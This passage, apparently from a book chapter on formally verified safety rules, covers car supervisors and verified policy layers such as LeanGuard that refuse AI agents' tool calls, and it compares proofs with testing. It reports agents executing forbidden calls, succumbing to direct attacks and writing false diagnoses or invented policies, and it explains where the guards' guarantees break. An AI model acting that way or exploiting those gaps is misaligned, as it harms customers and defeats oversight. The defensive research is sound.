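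On a normal trip the supervisor needs three paths: one out of the first parking lot, one along the road and one into the second lot. One path planner handles the lots and another handles the road. If the GPS sensor fails, or if a planner cannot find a path, the supervisor activates a safe stop planner. This planner has a library of stopping manoeuvres that the researchers computed in advance. It selects those that suit the current speed, discards any that would cause a collision, and picks the best of the rest according to where and when the car would stop. If the safe stop planner fails too, the supervisor orders emergency braking. Emergency braking may leave the car in a traffic lane, but the researchers considered this safer than driving on with a critical failure.

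The seven requirements are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇p means that p happens again and again, and ◇□p means that from some moment on, p stays true forever. The table gives each requirement in words, the pattern of its formula and the work needed to check it.

| Requirement | Pattern | Transitions explored | Seconds |
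|---|---|---|---|
| The car keeps reaching its goals, or stays forever in a safe stop or an emergency stop | □◇p ∨ ◇□q ∨ ◇□r | 127 million | 136 |
| The speed always returns to 0 | □◇p | 35 million | 38 |
| If the car is at its goal, all three paths were known | □(p → q) | 8 million | 10 |
| The car never passes the end of a path without knowing the next | □(p → q), three times | 8 million | 10 |
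| A safe stop happens only after an error, and only if the safe stop planner succeeded | □(p → q) | 8 million | 10 |
| An emergency stop happens only after an error, and only if the safe stop planner failed | □(p → q) | 8 million | 10 |
| A sensor failure leads to a safe stop or an emergency stop | □(p → ◇q) | 29 million | 32 |

The four requirements without ◇ are safety properties. The other three are progress properties with no deadline, so a car that kept driving for ten minutes after losing its GPS signal would still satisfy the last requirement if it eventually stopped.

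### Four minutes of checking

The team used SPIN, a model checker that starts from the initial state and explores every state reachable from it, whereas Z3 solves a formula built from the rules. For a progress property, SPIN also looks for loops in which the system could run forever without the required event, like the loop caused by the flickering fault signal in the three-mode car. This approach suits the KTH vehicle because its formal model contains six software components that run side by side and exchange messages through queues, so messages can arrive in many different orders.

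All seven requirements passed, and the checks took 247 seconds in total. The researchers also gave SPIN an eighth statement, that the car never reaches its goal, and expected it to fail. SPIN found a counterexample in 0.6 seconds, which showed that the car can complete a trip. This check was useful because a supervisor that left the car parked would satisfy five of the seven requirements.

Krook and colleagues ran SPIN repeatedly while developing the supervisor. Krook's 2019 thesis, *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars*, which includes the study, reports that this exposed bad requirements and bad solutions early. Neither the study nor the thesis lists or counts these errors, so readers cannot tell how many of them ordinary tests would have caught.

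In the vehicle trial's only scenario, the car left a parking lot and joined the road, and the researchers then injected a simulated GPS failure. In a computer simulation, the car promptly stopped outside the traffic lanes. In a drive with the real vehicle, it stopped in the safest position it could reach beside the road. The researchers supplied the failure signal themselves, so the trial tested only the response to a reported fault. They describe detecting faults as a hard problem for later research. Krook's later thesis, *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles* (2022), adds that the simulations and drives revealed no errors in the supervisor but were not exhaustive.

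The team chose the vehicle, the kinds of failure and the scenario, and reported its own results. A case study like this can show that the method is feasible, because a small group proved useful properties of a supervisor and ran it in a real car. It cannot show how often such projects succeed, because a team whose model checker ran out of memory has less reason to publish. It also does not show that the car is safer than it would have been if the same effort had gone into testing, because nobody built a second car that way for comparison.

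### What the KTH proof took for granted

SPIN checked the supervisor together with simplified descriptions of everything around it. In these descriptions, the researchers assumed the following:

- Each path planner answers every request, with either a path or a failure message.
- The ordinary trajectory planner can always stop the car at the end of a path.
- The safe stop planner can stop the car unless it reports a failure.
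- The emergency brake always works.
- The car stays within a fixed distance of the trajectory it is following.

The first assumption excludes a planner that never answers. A fail-closed supervisor would treat a late answer as a failure, and Mehmood and colleagues recommend a time limit for this reason. The fourth assumption excludes broken brakes, and Krook and colleagues describe steering or brake failures as an open question.

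Another gap is that the researchers checked the supervisor only on paths of one fixed length, because SPIN needs concrete numbers. Krook's 2019 thesis gives a maximum of 1,500 small distance steps and says that SPIN could not handle many more. The supervisor works with paths of any length, and Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*, say that one can argue by induction that the result is general. That is plausible, because the supervisor reacts to events such as "near the end of the path" rather than to absolute positions. But SPIN did not check this induction. The Lean proof about arbitrary top speeds needed an explicit argument for the same kind of step.

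The link from formal model to running code was partly manual. The researchers designed the supervisor in Stateflow, a graphical tool for state machines, which automatically generated the C++ code for the car. They found no freely available program to translate Stateflow into SPIN's input language, so they translated the design by hand, which was manageable because it used only a small part of Stateflow. The poster for *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* lists among its lessons that one can verify an implementation as well as a design, but that the manual modelling this requires is prone to error. In his 2022 thesis, Krook calls the need to keep the two versions consistent a weak point. If a programmer changes the Stateflow design but forgets to update the SPIN version, the old proof still passes but no longer applies to the car's code.

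The proof also does not establish how often the car will brake in its lane. It guarantees that the supervisor requests a safe stop when it should, but the safe stop planner may find no suitable manoeuvre. The car then makes an emergency stop in its lane, which Krook and colleagues consider riskier. They suggest storing earlier manoeuvres for use when the planner finds no new one. Black-Box Simplex is designed around such a store. In the KTH car, a stored manoeuvre would also have to remain safe as traffic moved, and checking it against parked obstacles would not guarantee that.

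### Generating the supervisor from its requirements

Writing a supervisor, translating it by hand and checking it again after every change is slow. In their 2020 study, Krook, Kianfar and Fabian tried synthesis, in which a program generates a supervisor that satisfies the requirements, given a description of the surroundings. They used the tools Supremica and TuLiP on the last part of the KTH trip. Each generated a supervisor in less than a second, Supremica's with 116 states and TuLiP's with 73.

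Both supervisors satisfied their formal specifications, but one of those specifications was wrong. The researchers wanted the car to use emergency braking only if no safe stop was available. Their formula required only that some failure had occurred. TuLiP's supervisor happened to behave as they wanted. Supremica removes only the actions that the specification forbids, so its supervisor allowed either a safe stop or emergency braking after a sensor failure. The researchers noticed the mistake in a diagram of that supervisor. With TuLiP's result alone, they might have missed it, and a later change to the requirements could have led to the unwanted behavior.

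The researchers caught a second mistake in the same way. TuLiP's supervisor stopped the car by withdrawing its path, as if the car could halt instantly. The description of the surroundings allowed this because it didn't include stopping distance. They added a requirement that the supervisor not withdraw a path while the car is driving.

Krook's 2022 thesis describes an earlier attempt to repair a lane-change program. Other researchers had used Supremica to verify the program and found several faults, one of which proved hard to correct manually. Krook and colleagues then used Supremica to generate a patch, which met the specification by restricting the values the program could receive as inputs. No program can impose such a restriction on the outside world, but the patch did so because the formal model did not separate what the program controls from what it only observes. A fallback rule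 with the same flaw would guarantee a safe response to every fault by preventing the monitor from reporting any.

Krook's 2022 thesis estimates that people struggle to understand a generated supervisor once it has more than about 20 closely connected states. Inspection exposed both mistakes in the safe stop study, so finding such mistakes in larger supervisors will require another method. Simulation is one option, but it brings back the testing that synthesis was meant to reduce.

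### Pulling over among other cars

The KTH check followed one car along its path and left other traffic to the planners. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, include other cars in a proof about pulling over to the side of the road. They build on responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that treats each car as a black box and limits how it may behave towards others. For a car following another in one lane, the rule requires a gap larger than

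vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

or larger than 0 if this expression is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a comfortable rate b. The front car may brake at up to c. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

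For example, if both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8, the required gap is 40.4 metres. If the rear car could respond instantly, 25 metres would be enough. The other 15.4 metres are needed because of the delay, like the extra 10 units in the three-mode car.

This rule can serve directly as the switching condition in Simplex. The AI drives while the gap is large enough, and the backup controller brakes when the gap is about to become too small. The AI regains control only when the gap exceeds the required minimum by some margin, which makes rapid switching less likely.

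Braking in lane avoids a collision but does not get the car to the shoulder. Eberhart and colleagues therefore layer two fallbacks. The first changes lanes and stops at a chosen place beside the road, and its proof assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed. If another car speeds up or slows down, the second fallback takes over, which follows the distance rule above but no longer guarantees that the car will reach the chosen place.

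To prove this, they use a program logic called differential Floyd–Hoare logic with interruptions. Ordinary Floyd–Hoare logic, which dates from the 1960s, attaches to each piece of a program a condition that must hold before it runs and another that will hold afterwards. The new version handles continuous motion and has statements with five parts:

A : [P] α [Q] : G

If the manoeuvre α starts where P is true, and the assumption A holds throughout, then α finishes, Q is true at the end, and G is true the whole time. For pulling over, Q means that the car has stopped at the chosen place, and G means that it never collides. The statement contains both a progress property and a safety property. Another construct, "α as long as A", interrupts a manoeuvre as soon as its assumption fails, even halfway through a lane change, and lets another manoeuvre begin.

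The layered system has two guarantees. If the other cars hold their speed, which is the stronger assumption, the car reaches its stopping place without a collision. Under the weaker assumption, it still avoids collisions but may stop elsewhere. In the logic, both guarantees follow from separate proofs about the two fallbacks, so an engineer who changes one fallback can keep the proof of the other. Eberhart and colleagues implemented the system and report that it stayed safe in their experiments and reached the stopping place when that was possible.

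They write that controllers backed by logical proofs "never go wrong", which is too strong because, in their own notation, the guarantee holds only if A does. For example, a front car that hits a wall stops faster than any braking rate c, and the distance rule does not cover that case. The layers help because when one assumption fails, a weaker one may still hold, but the last layer has assumptions too. The pull-over proof describes the motion of the cars in more detail than the KTH check, while the KTH check covers software components whose messages can arrive in different orders. A driverless car needs both kinds of proof, and both must use the same guarantees between components.

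## Verified rules that refuse actions by AI agents

An AI agent that works through software tools can usually reach a safe state more easily than a car that loses its AI component, because the car still has to brake. When a program refuses an agent's bank transfer, the system reaches its safe state in a single step. An engineer therefore only has to prove that the program refuses whenever it should, and needs no ranking function or set of recoverable states.

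When rules can refuse an AI's actions, the proof also doesn't have to model the language model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes the AI can emit any action its software can express, and requires the surrounding layer to enforce the rules against all of them. The proofs about the three-mode car treated its AI the same way.

Some refusals do harm. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the program then refuses the replacement booking, the customer has no seat. A designer who chooses refusal as the safe state therefore has to check that it is acceptable for the system to stay in each state between two actions, or make the program treat the two actions as one.

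### How missing data turns into permission

Suppose a payment program follows this two-line rule:

```
blocked = the recipient is on the fraud list
allow   = the amount is at most 100, and not blocked
```

If the program looks up the recipient in a database and gets no response, many programs would record `blocked` as false. "Not blocked" is then true, and a payment of 50 can go to anyone, including the people on the list. The car monitor that raised no alarm when its distance reading was missing had the same kind of defect.

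Recording the missing answer as "true" would repair this rule but break others. A rule that allows payments to recipients on an approved list would then allow payments to anyone if the list were missing. No single default is safe for both rules, because "not" swaps true and false. The program needs a third result, "error", and has to keep it separate from true and false until the final decision. Lean's type `Option Bool` has these three values: `some true`, `some false` and `none`.

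```lean
def allowRisky (listed : Option Bool) : Bool :=
  !(listed.getD false)

def allowSafe : Option Bool → Bool
  | some listed => !listed
  | none        => false
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `getD false` replaces a missing answer with "false". With no data, `allowRisky` returns true and `allowSafe` returns false, so `allowSafe` is fail-closed.

Rules that use "or" need similar care. Under the rule "allow if a manager has approved the payment or the recipient is not on the fraud list", a manager's approval makes the condition true even when the list is missing. A designer may accept this. A stricter evaluator refuses whenever any relevant part of the rule produces an error, but this also stops some payments that the missing data could not have affected.

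### Permits, requirements and forbids

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that intercepts each tool call an agent proposes and checks it against a policy written in Lean 4. The agent never writes rules, proofs or approval records. Separate software, called the adapter, reads the real database and derives the facts the policy needs. A message claiming that the customer has already agreed does not count as evidence.

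A policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in an authorized class, and LeanGuard refuses any action without one. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold. For example, before an agent exchanges an item in an online shop, the customer must own the order, the shop must have delivered it, and the customer must have confirmed this exact exchange. A forbid blocks an action even if a permit allows it.

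Many conditions depend on what happened earlier, so LeanGuard has three operators that look into the past:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| PREVIOUS p | p held at the preceding relevant event |
| ONCE p | an event matching p occurred earlier |
| p SINCE q | q occurred earlier, and p has held continuously since then |

Each operator can have a time window, such as the last ten minutes, and a scope, such as one order. Suppose an agent reads order A, reads order B, and then proposes a change to order A. Over the whole conversation, the previous event is the reading of B. Within the scope of order A, it is the reading of A, so a rule that requires an agent to read an order before changing it should use that scope.

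The requirements for the KTH car used operators that refer to future events, and one such as "a sensor failure eventually leads to a stop" cannot be judged true or false at the moment of failure. LeanGuard's operators refer to a finite, recorded history, so LeanGuard can reach a decision before the tool runs. Rules of this kind can express only safety properties, so they can prevent a refund without confirmation but cannot ensure that the customer eventually gets a refund.

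### The admission formula and its theorem

For a context c, which consists of the proposed call, the facts from the adapter and the recorded history, LeanGuard decides as follows:

allow(c) ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

The p's, r's and f's are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. At least one permit and every requirement must be true, and every forbid must be false. If no permit applies, the first bracket is false and LeanGuard refuses the call. The third bracket negates the forbids, so a missing fact there could cause the call to be permitted. The last condition prevents this by requiring every relevant part of the policy to evaluate without an error.

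The code that evaluates these formulas could still contain a mistake, for instance in how it counts a time window. Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of the policy language a second time, independently of the code, in LeanLTL, a Lean library for linear temporal logic. LeanLTL's operators refer to later entries in a sequence, so the researchers listed events from newest to oldest. ONCE then becomes "eventually", PREVIOUS becomes "next" and SINCE becomes "until". They used the strong form of "next", which is false when there is no next entry, so a PREVIOUS formula is false at the earliest event.

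A Lean proof shows that, for every history, LeanGuard's evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the LeanLTL version. The proof covers single formulas, then the combination of rules, then the complete decision with its error condition. "Exactly when" matters because a program that refused every call would satisfy the weaker theorem "if LeanGuard allows a call, the policy does too". Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so LeanGuard need not construct a proof for each call. A script also rejects any theorem that depends on `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom.

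### Calls whose outcome nobody knows

An agent may send a refund request and receive no reply. The refund may have gone through, so a second attempt could pay the customer twice. If the history records only confirmed successes, it will not contain the first attempt, so a rule that allows one refund per order would allow the second.

LeanGuard records each action in its history before the tool runs, and later marks the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. A single-use action becomes unavailable as soon as it is recorded, and an action with an unknown outcome still counts against any limit. For example, if the daily limit is 100 and a refund of 60 gets no reply, LeanGuard refuses a further refund of 50. The customer may have to wait for someone to find out whether the first refund went through.

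LeanGuard treats approvals similarly. A confirmation applies only to one action with its exact details and to the state of the database at that time, and the agent can use it only once.

### What the experiments measured

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In τ²-bench, the first of their two benchmarks, simulated customers ask an agent for help with a shop, an airline or a telephone company. The policies for its 278 tasks contained 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean.

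Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. Seventeen broke a rule about earlier events, and 14 broke a rule about the current state. The number may be higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether a customer had agreed. With LeanGuard, the agents executed no forbidden calls. The theorem already implies this, so the result mainly confirms that the researchers connected the program correctly.

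The effect on useful work was harder to predict. Unguarded agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks. With LeanGuard, they completed 68.9 percent when refusals came without an explanation and 70.9 percent when refusals named the broken rule and added a hint. Chance could easily account for the gap between 72.7 and 70.9, but that does not show that the guard has no effect on task completion. Success on shop tasks fell from 73.9 to 66.0 percent, while it rose slightly in the other two domains. When the researchers ran one model four times on each task of the benchmark's official test set, its success rate on shop tasks fell from 86.9 to 75.0 percent. One possible reason is a LeanGuard rule that lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the shop's own policy.

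The second benchmark, DTap, includes ordinary tasks and attempts to make an agent do harm. In a direct attack, the harmful request goes to the agent itself. Under a read-only policy, which let agents read records but not change them, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and the success rate of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

| Domain | Ordinary tasks, unguarded | Ordinary tasks, guarded | Direct attacks, unguarded | Direct attacks, guarded |
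|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros for travel, finance and law are weak evidence about a policy that would let the agent do its job, because an agent that may not change anything cannot book a trip for an attacker or a customer. Telecom is more informative because its ordinary tasks rarely change a record, and the agents solved as many of them as before. The medical figures partly reflect the test's design, since the policy refused to register patients and most later steps had no patient to refer to. The percentages also leave out more than 3,000 episodes that produced no verdict, for example because a conversation grew too long.

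### The cost of refusing

LeanGuard's proof would hold just as well for a policy that refused every call, so it says nothing about how many refusals are necessary. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy refusals on τ²-bench by what the agent would have had to do instead:

| What the agent needed to do | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools instead | 534 |
| Take an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
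| Change a value in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, since the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, since the rules do not allow the action | 153 |

In almost four-fifths of these cases, the agent had a permitted way to proceed but seldom found it. After an unexplained refusal, the agents recovered 5.5 percent of the actions LeanGuard had stopped, and often just sent the same call again. With an explanation, they recovered 9.1 percent.

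When a policy refuses a call, LeanGuard's repair tactic can search a short list of edits for one that preserves the user's intent, as far as a written condition can define it. The tactic proves in Lean that the policy would allow the edited call, but this does not show that the customer wants it. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the tactic can reduce the amount to 40. It found a repair for 88 of the 252 refusals that depended on a value in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran this search after the experiment, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases the agent had later made the same change unprompted, and 16 of those tasks succeeded.

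*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service from Amazon Web Services that refuses tool access by default and uses automated reasoning to find rules that conflict. Before a team accepts a new rule, the service shows which of the agent's recorded calls the rule would have blocked. The team can weigh the number of blocked calls against the risk, but the number is a useful estimate only as far as future calls resemble past ones.

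### Harm that needs no tool

Sankar and colleagues examined all 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard and found that it had allowed no call that changed a record. In 158 cases, it had allowed no calls at all. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount, an invented company policy or a false diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark scores only by the reply, the success rate fell from 41.0 to 30.2 percent. Rules about tool calls do not apply to these replies, and judging them would require a learned classifier, which would limit what could be proved.

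Other calls do act through a tool, but their effects are not clear in advance. A request to cancel order 17 has a clear meaning, whereas a shell command can start any program, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can predict the behavior of every program. LeanGuard refuses any call whose effect it cannot determine. On DTap it refused 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands and 835 orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, whose cost it could not compare with a limit. *Tether* (2026), another verified policy engine for agents, instead runs actions in a sandbox and infers their meaning from the processes, files and network calls they involve.

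### The links that Lean did not check

Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the facts reflect the real system and every call that matters passes through LeanGuard. Several parts of the system that the proof does not cover must work for the guarantee to mean what a customer would expect.

If the adapter reads the wrong customer's record, LeanGuard correctly applies the policy to the wrong facts. During the τ²-bench runs, the adapter failed on 72 calls because of the precision of a price, and LeanGuard refused them all. Fail-closed evaluation catches failures that produce an error, as these did, but it doesn't catch a wrong value that looks plausible, because that causes no error.

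For consent, the theorem covers whether an unused confirmation exists, but not whether that confirmation correctly reflects the conversation. In the experiment, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen. The researchers later found that it had generated some confirmations incorrectly, including one that left out the customer's limit on the payment.

A language model also drafted the policy from the benchmark's written instructions, and people corrected it by hand. They formalized only the rules that a program can enforce on tool calls. A second language model, acting as a judge, still found violations of the written instructions in 6.5 percent of guarded episodes, compared with 9.7 percent of unguarded ones. Some of these findings were the judge's mistakes. Others involved rules missing from the Lean policy, such as one against transferring a customer to a human too early.

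### Checking a change of permissions with Z3

Agents that are often refused will need more permissions, and somebody has to decide whether to grant them. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runtime keeps an agent in a sandbox and enforces its policy from outside. The policy specifies which program may contact which destination, by which method and on which path. According to NVIDIA, an agent that reaches a limit can propose a policy change, and a person gives the final approval.

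A person who reviews many such proposals from a long-running agent may overlook what one of them allows. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies Z3 to this problem, following earlier work at Amazon Web Services on access policies for cloud computing. The basic containment check is whether the new policy allows any request outside a given boundary. Suppose an agent may read anything under `/reports/` and proposes a rule that would let it both read and post under the narrower path `/reports/2026/`.

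```python
from z3 import *

method, path = Strings("method path")

boundary = And(method == "GET", PrefixOf("/reports/", path))
proposed = And(Or(method == "GET", method == "POST"),
               PrefixOf("/reports/2026/", path))

s = Solver()
s.add(proposed, Not(boundary))
print(s.check())   # sat
```

Z3 returns `sat` along with a request that the proposal would allow and the boundary does not, here a POST to `/reports/2026/`. A reviewer who noticed only the narrower path might have thought the change was a restriction. If the proposal allowed only GET, Z3 would return `unsat`, meaning that the proposal allows no request of any length outside the boundary. If the old policy is used as the boundary, every real extension produces `sat`, so a company that wants to approve some extensions automatically has to write down the widest permissions it would ever accept and use those as the boundary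 instead.

*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, November 2026) gives the reasons for moving these policies to Cedar, an open policy language. One is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable. Raman also announced policies that take time into account, which are needed because a containment check considers one request at a time. An agent may be allowed to read a salary file and to post on a public website, and each request is acceptable by itself. A rule that stops the agent from posting after it has read the file must check the agent's history, as LeanGuard's ONCE does.

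In an August 2026 post, NVIDIA's OpenShell researchers also considered robot actions generated by an AI. Refusal is a weaker fallback for a robot than for a payment program, because an arm swinging a load keeps moving when a program rejects its next command. The program therefore also needs a verified way to stop the arm, like the backup plans in the Simplex architecture.

### A proof for every trade

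LeanGuard runs a decision procedure that Lean has checked in advance. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) instead proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which requires a separate proof for each action by a financial agent. Compliance officers write their rules in English, and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle translates them into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, the protocol generates a Lean statement that the trade satisfies the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof of that statement.

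This design is fail-closed because it refuses any trade without a proof of compliance. But it labels every such trade "refuted", even though failing to prove that a trade complies does not show that it breaks a rule. This matters for the records because US law requires lenders to give consumers specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and Rashie plans to have a language model derive these reasons from the failed proof. If the proof failed only because a tactic was too weak, there is no accurate reason to report.

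Rashie's design also stores limits on capital and prices as Lean axioms. Suppose one department's document sets a limit to 100 and another's sets the same limit to 200. Together, these axioms imply that 100 = 200. Lean could then prove that every trade complies, and the gate would let them all through. LeanGuard's checks are ordinary definitions instead, and Lean rejects a second definition of the same name.

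Rashie names the translation from English as the system's primary vulnerability. One of the sample rules forbids "trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". Aristotle could translate this as a limit on each trade, which would let an agent spend all the capital in ten trades, or as a limit on the day's total, which would stop the agent at 10%. Both versions compile, so only a person who knows what the compliance officer meant can choose between them.

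Rashie promises decisions within microseconds, based on an average of 5 microseconds in Amazon's tests of the Cedar policy language. Those tests measured how fast a Lean description of the language evaluates a request, but not how long it takes to find and check a new proof for each trade.

### A list of what the proof leaves out

A permission can also expire between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for instance after someone rewrote the approved script.

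Rechecking each fact just before an action can still allow an action that no valid approval covers. Suppose an agent wants to update a support ticket that is now at version 8. Approval 3 is still valid but applies to version 7, while approval 4 applies to version 8 but its owner has withdrawn it. If a program checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether any approval on record is for the current version, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's rule therefore requires a single justification to pass every check (∃J ∀s, where J is a justification and s is a check), whereas the faulty program accepts a different justification for each check (∀s ∃J). The service must apply the rule and make the change in one indivisible operation, so that nothing can happen in between.

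Lean proofs show that the selection never mixes justifications and that every change made through the protected service had a complete justification when it was made. In 12 coding tasks, an owner withdrew permission to publish without telling the agent. A service that checked only the version still published all 12 changes, while the protected service published none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agents then published to a test environment for which they had separate permission. The task's instructions had named this alternative, so the refusal caused little disruption.

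Santos-Grueiro lists the components that the proof trusts: the service that makes the change, the program that selects a justification, the policy, and the systems that issue approvals and version numbers. The guarantee also explicitly excludes four things:

- trusted components that an attacker has taken over, or that issue false or duplicate records;
- facts that the policy does not mention, and actions that bypass the protected service;
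- completion of the task, recovery after a failure, and the choice between several authorized actions;
- information that the agent has already disclosed.

A reviewer can turn each entry into a question about a particular installation, such as whether any other program can write to the same database. The third entry means that the proof contains no progress property, so the theorem still holds even if the service refuses every change while the system that issues approvals is down.

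## Proof and testing compared on the same rules

Most companies test their fallback rules instead of proving properties of them. Researchers have run both tests and solvers on the same rules, which had known defects, to see what each approach misses. Simple probability predicts many of the results.

### The chance that every test misses

Suppose a fraction p of all possible inputs breaks a rule. One random test misses the defect with probability 1 − p, so n independent random tests all miss it with probability

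(1 − p)ⁿ

For example, a rule might fail only when twelve yes-or-no conditions hold at once, such as a low battery and a wet road. If each condition independently holds in half of the tests, p is 1/2¹², or 1 in 4,096. The probability that 1,000 tests all miss the defect is then (4095/4096)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 78 percent. A tester would need about 12,300 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

| Conditions that must coincide | Inputs that fail | Chance that 1,000 random tests all miss |
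|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 | less than 1 in a million |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 38% |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 78% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

Inputs that don't affect a defect don't make it harder for random tests to find. A rule set with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion combinations, far too many to try, but if a defect depends on only six of the inputs, random tests will find it almost at once.

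Rules with memory are harder to test at random, because exposing a defect can require particular events in a particular order. Suppose a controller can receive five kinds of event, and only one sequence of six events breaks a rule. A random sequence of six has a 1 in 15,625 chance of being that sequence, so 1,000 random tests have a 94 percent chance of missing it. An SMT solver's work depends on the structure of the rules, not on the chance that a random test hits the defect, so a rare defect is not necessarily hard for it to find.

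### What a run of passed tests supports

The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate when every test passes. If (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, a run of n passes would happen only one time in twenty. Solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n passes and no failures, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand passes support a failure rate below 3 in 1,000. The twelve-condition defect has a rate well below that limit, so the tests don't rule it out. As with a learned monitor, the tests must also resemble real use. If low batteries and wet roads tend to occur together in winter, the defect will be more common on the road than in uniform random tests.

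Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for aircraft software that is allowed a failure probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. That limit corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testers who ran 10,000 copies side by side would wait 114 years, on average, to see one. Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how quickly the failure rates of six experimental programs fell as programmers removed bugs. Even for the program that improved fastest, the last bug that had to be removed would take about 45,000 years to appear.

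Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine evidence with a prior belief. For an observer who starts with no particular belief, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failure, so a billion hours without failure give only an even chance of a second billion. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds of a million hours without failure, must more or less believe the software is that reliable before testing it.

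Testing would take much less time for a fallback rule that acts only after a rare fault. Butler and Finelli's aircraft software reads ten inputs per second, and the expected wait for a failure is over a million years. They calculated that the wait drops to 16 days for a system that receives an input only once a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because such systems are not usually real-time systems. But such a rule resembles the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, for which Littlewood and Strigini consider the probability of failure per demand a suitable measure. By the rule of three, about 41 million simulated faults without a wrong response would support the one-in-a-billion requirement, and at ten tests per second they would take 48 days. The simulated faults would have to resemble the real ones, however. The shorter testing time also does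 not apply to the monitor, because it has to judge every reading.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges each result is right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

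### What coverage and guided search recover

Testers rarely rely on chance alone. Many measure coverage, for example whether their tests have made every "if" in the program both true and false. If the code has a separate branch for the twelve conditions, a coverage report shows that no test has entered it, and the tester can write one that does. Coverage helps less when the defect is a missing condition. The faulty infant-fever rules had no branch for a high white-cell count, so tests could cover every branch without including an infant whose only abnormal finding was a high count.

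Guided testing uses the result of each test to choose the next one. Suppose a car must never hit an obstacle, and a simulated drive ends with a gap of 12. If a slightly different drive ends with a gap of 9, it is closer to a violation, so the search keeps it and varies it again. This method, called hill climbing, can find a rare failure quickly if small changes in the input gradually bring the failure nearer. With yes-or-no conditions, the result often doesn't show whether a test came closer to a failure, because a rule with twelve conditions may behave the same when eleven of them hold as when none do.

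*Six years later* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2025) measured how much guidance can add. It used results from two 2023 competitions on 1,173 C programs, each with a known bug. Every tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. A plain random test generator found 293 of the bugs, the best model checker found 667, and the best test generator found 964. But almost all the test generators used formal methods internally, so the comparison was partly between two uses of the same techniques. And since every program had a bug, no tool could gain by proving a program correct.

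Running more tests of the same kind brings diminishing returns. *One Evaluation of Model-Based Testing and its Automation* (2005), a study of automotive software, found that six times as many tests detected only 11 percent more errors. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent failures show up first, so the remaining defects rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

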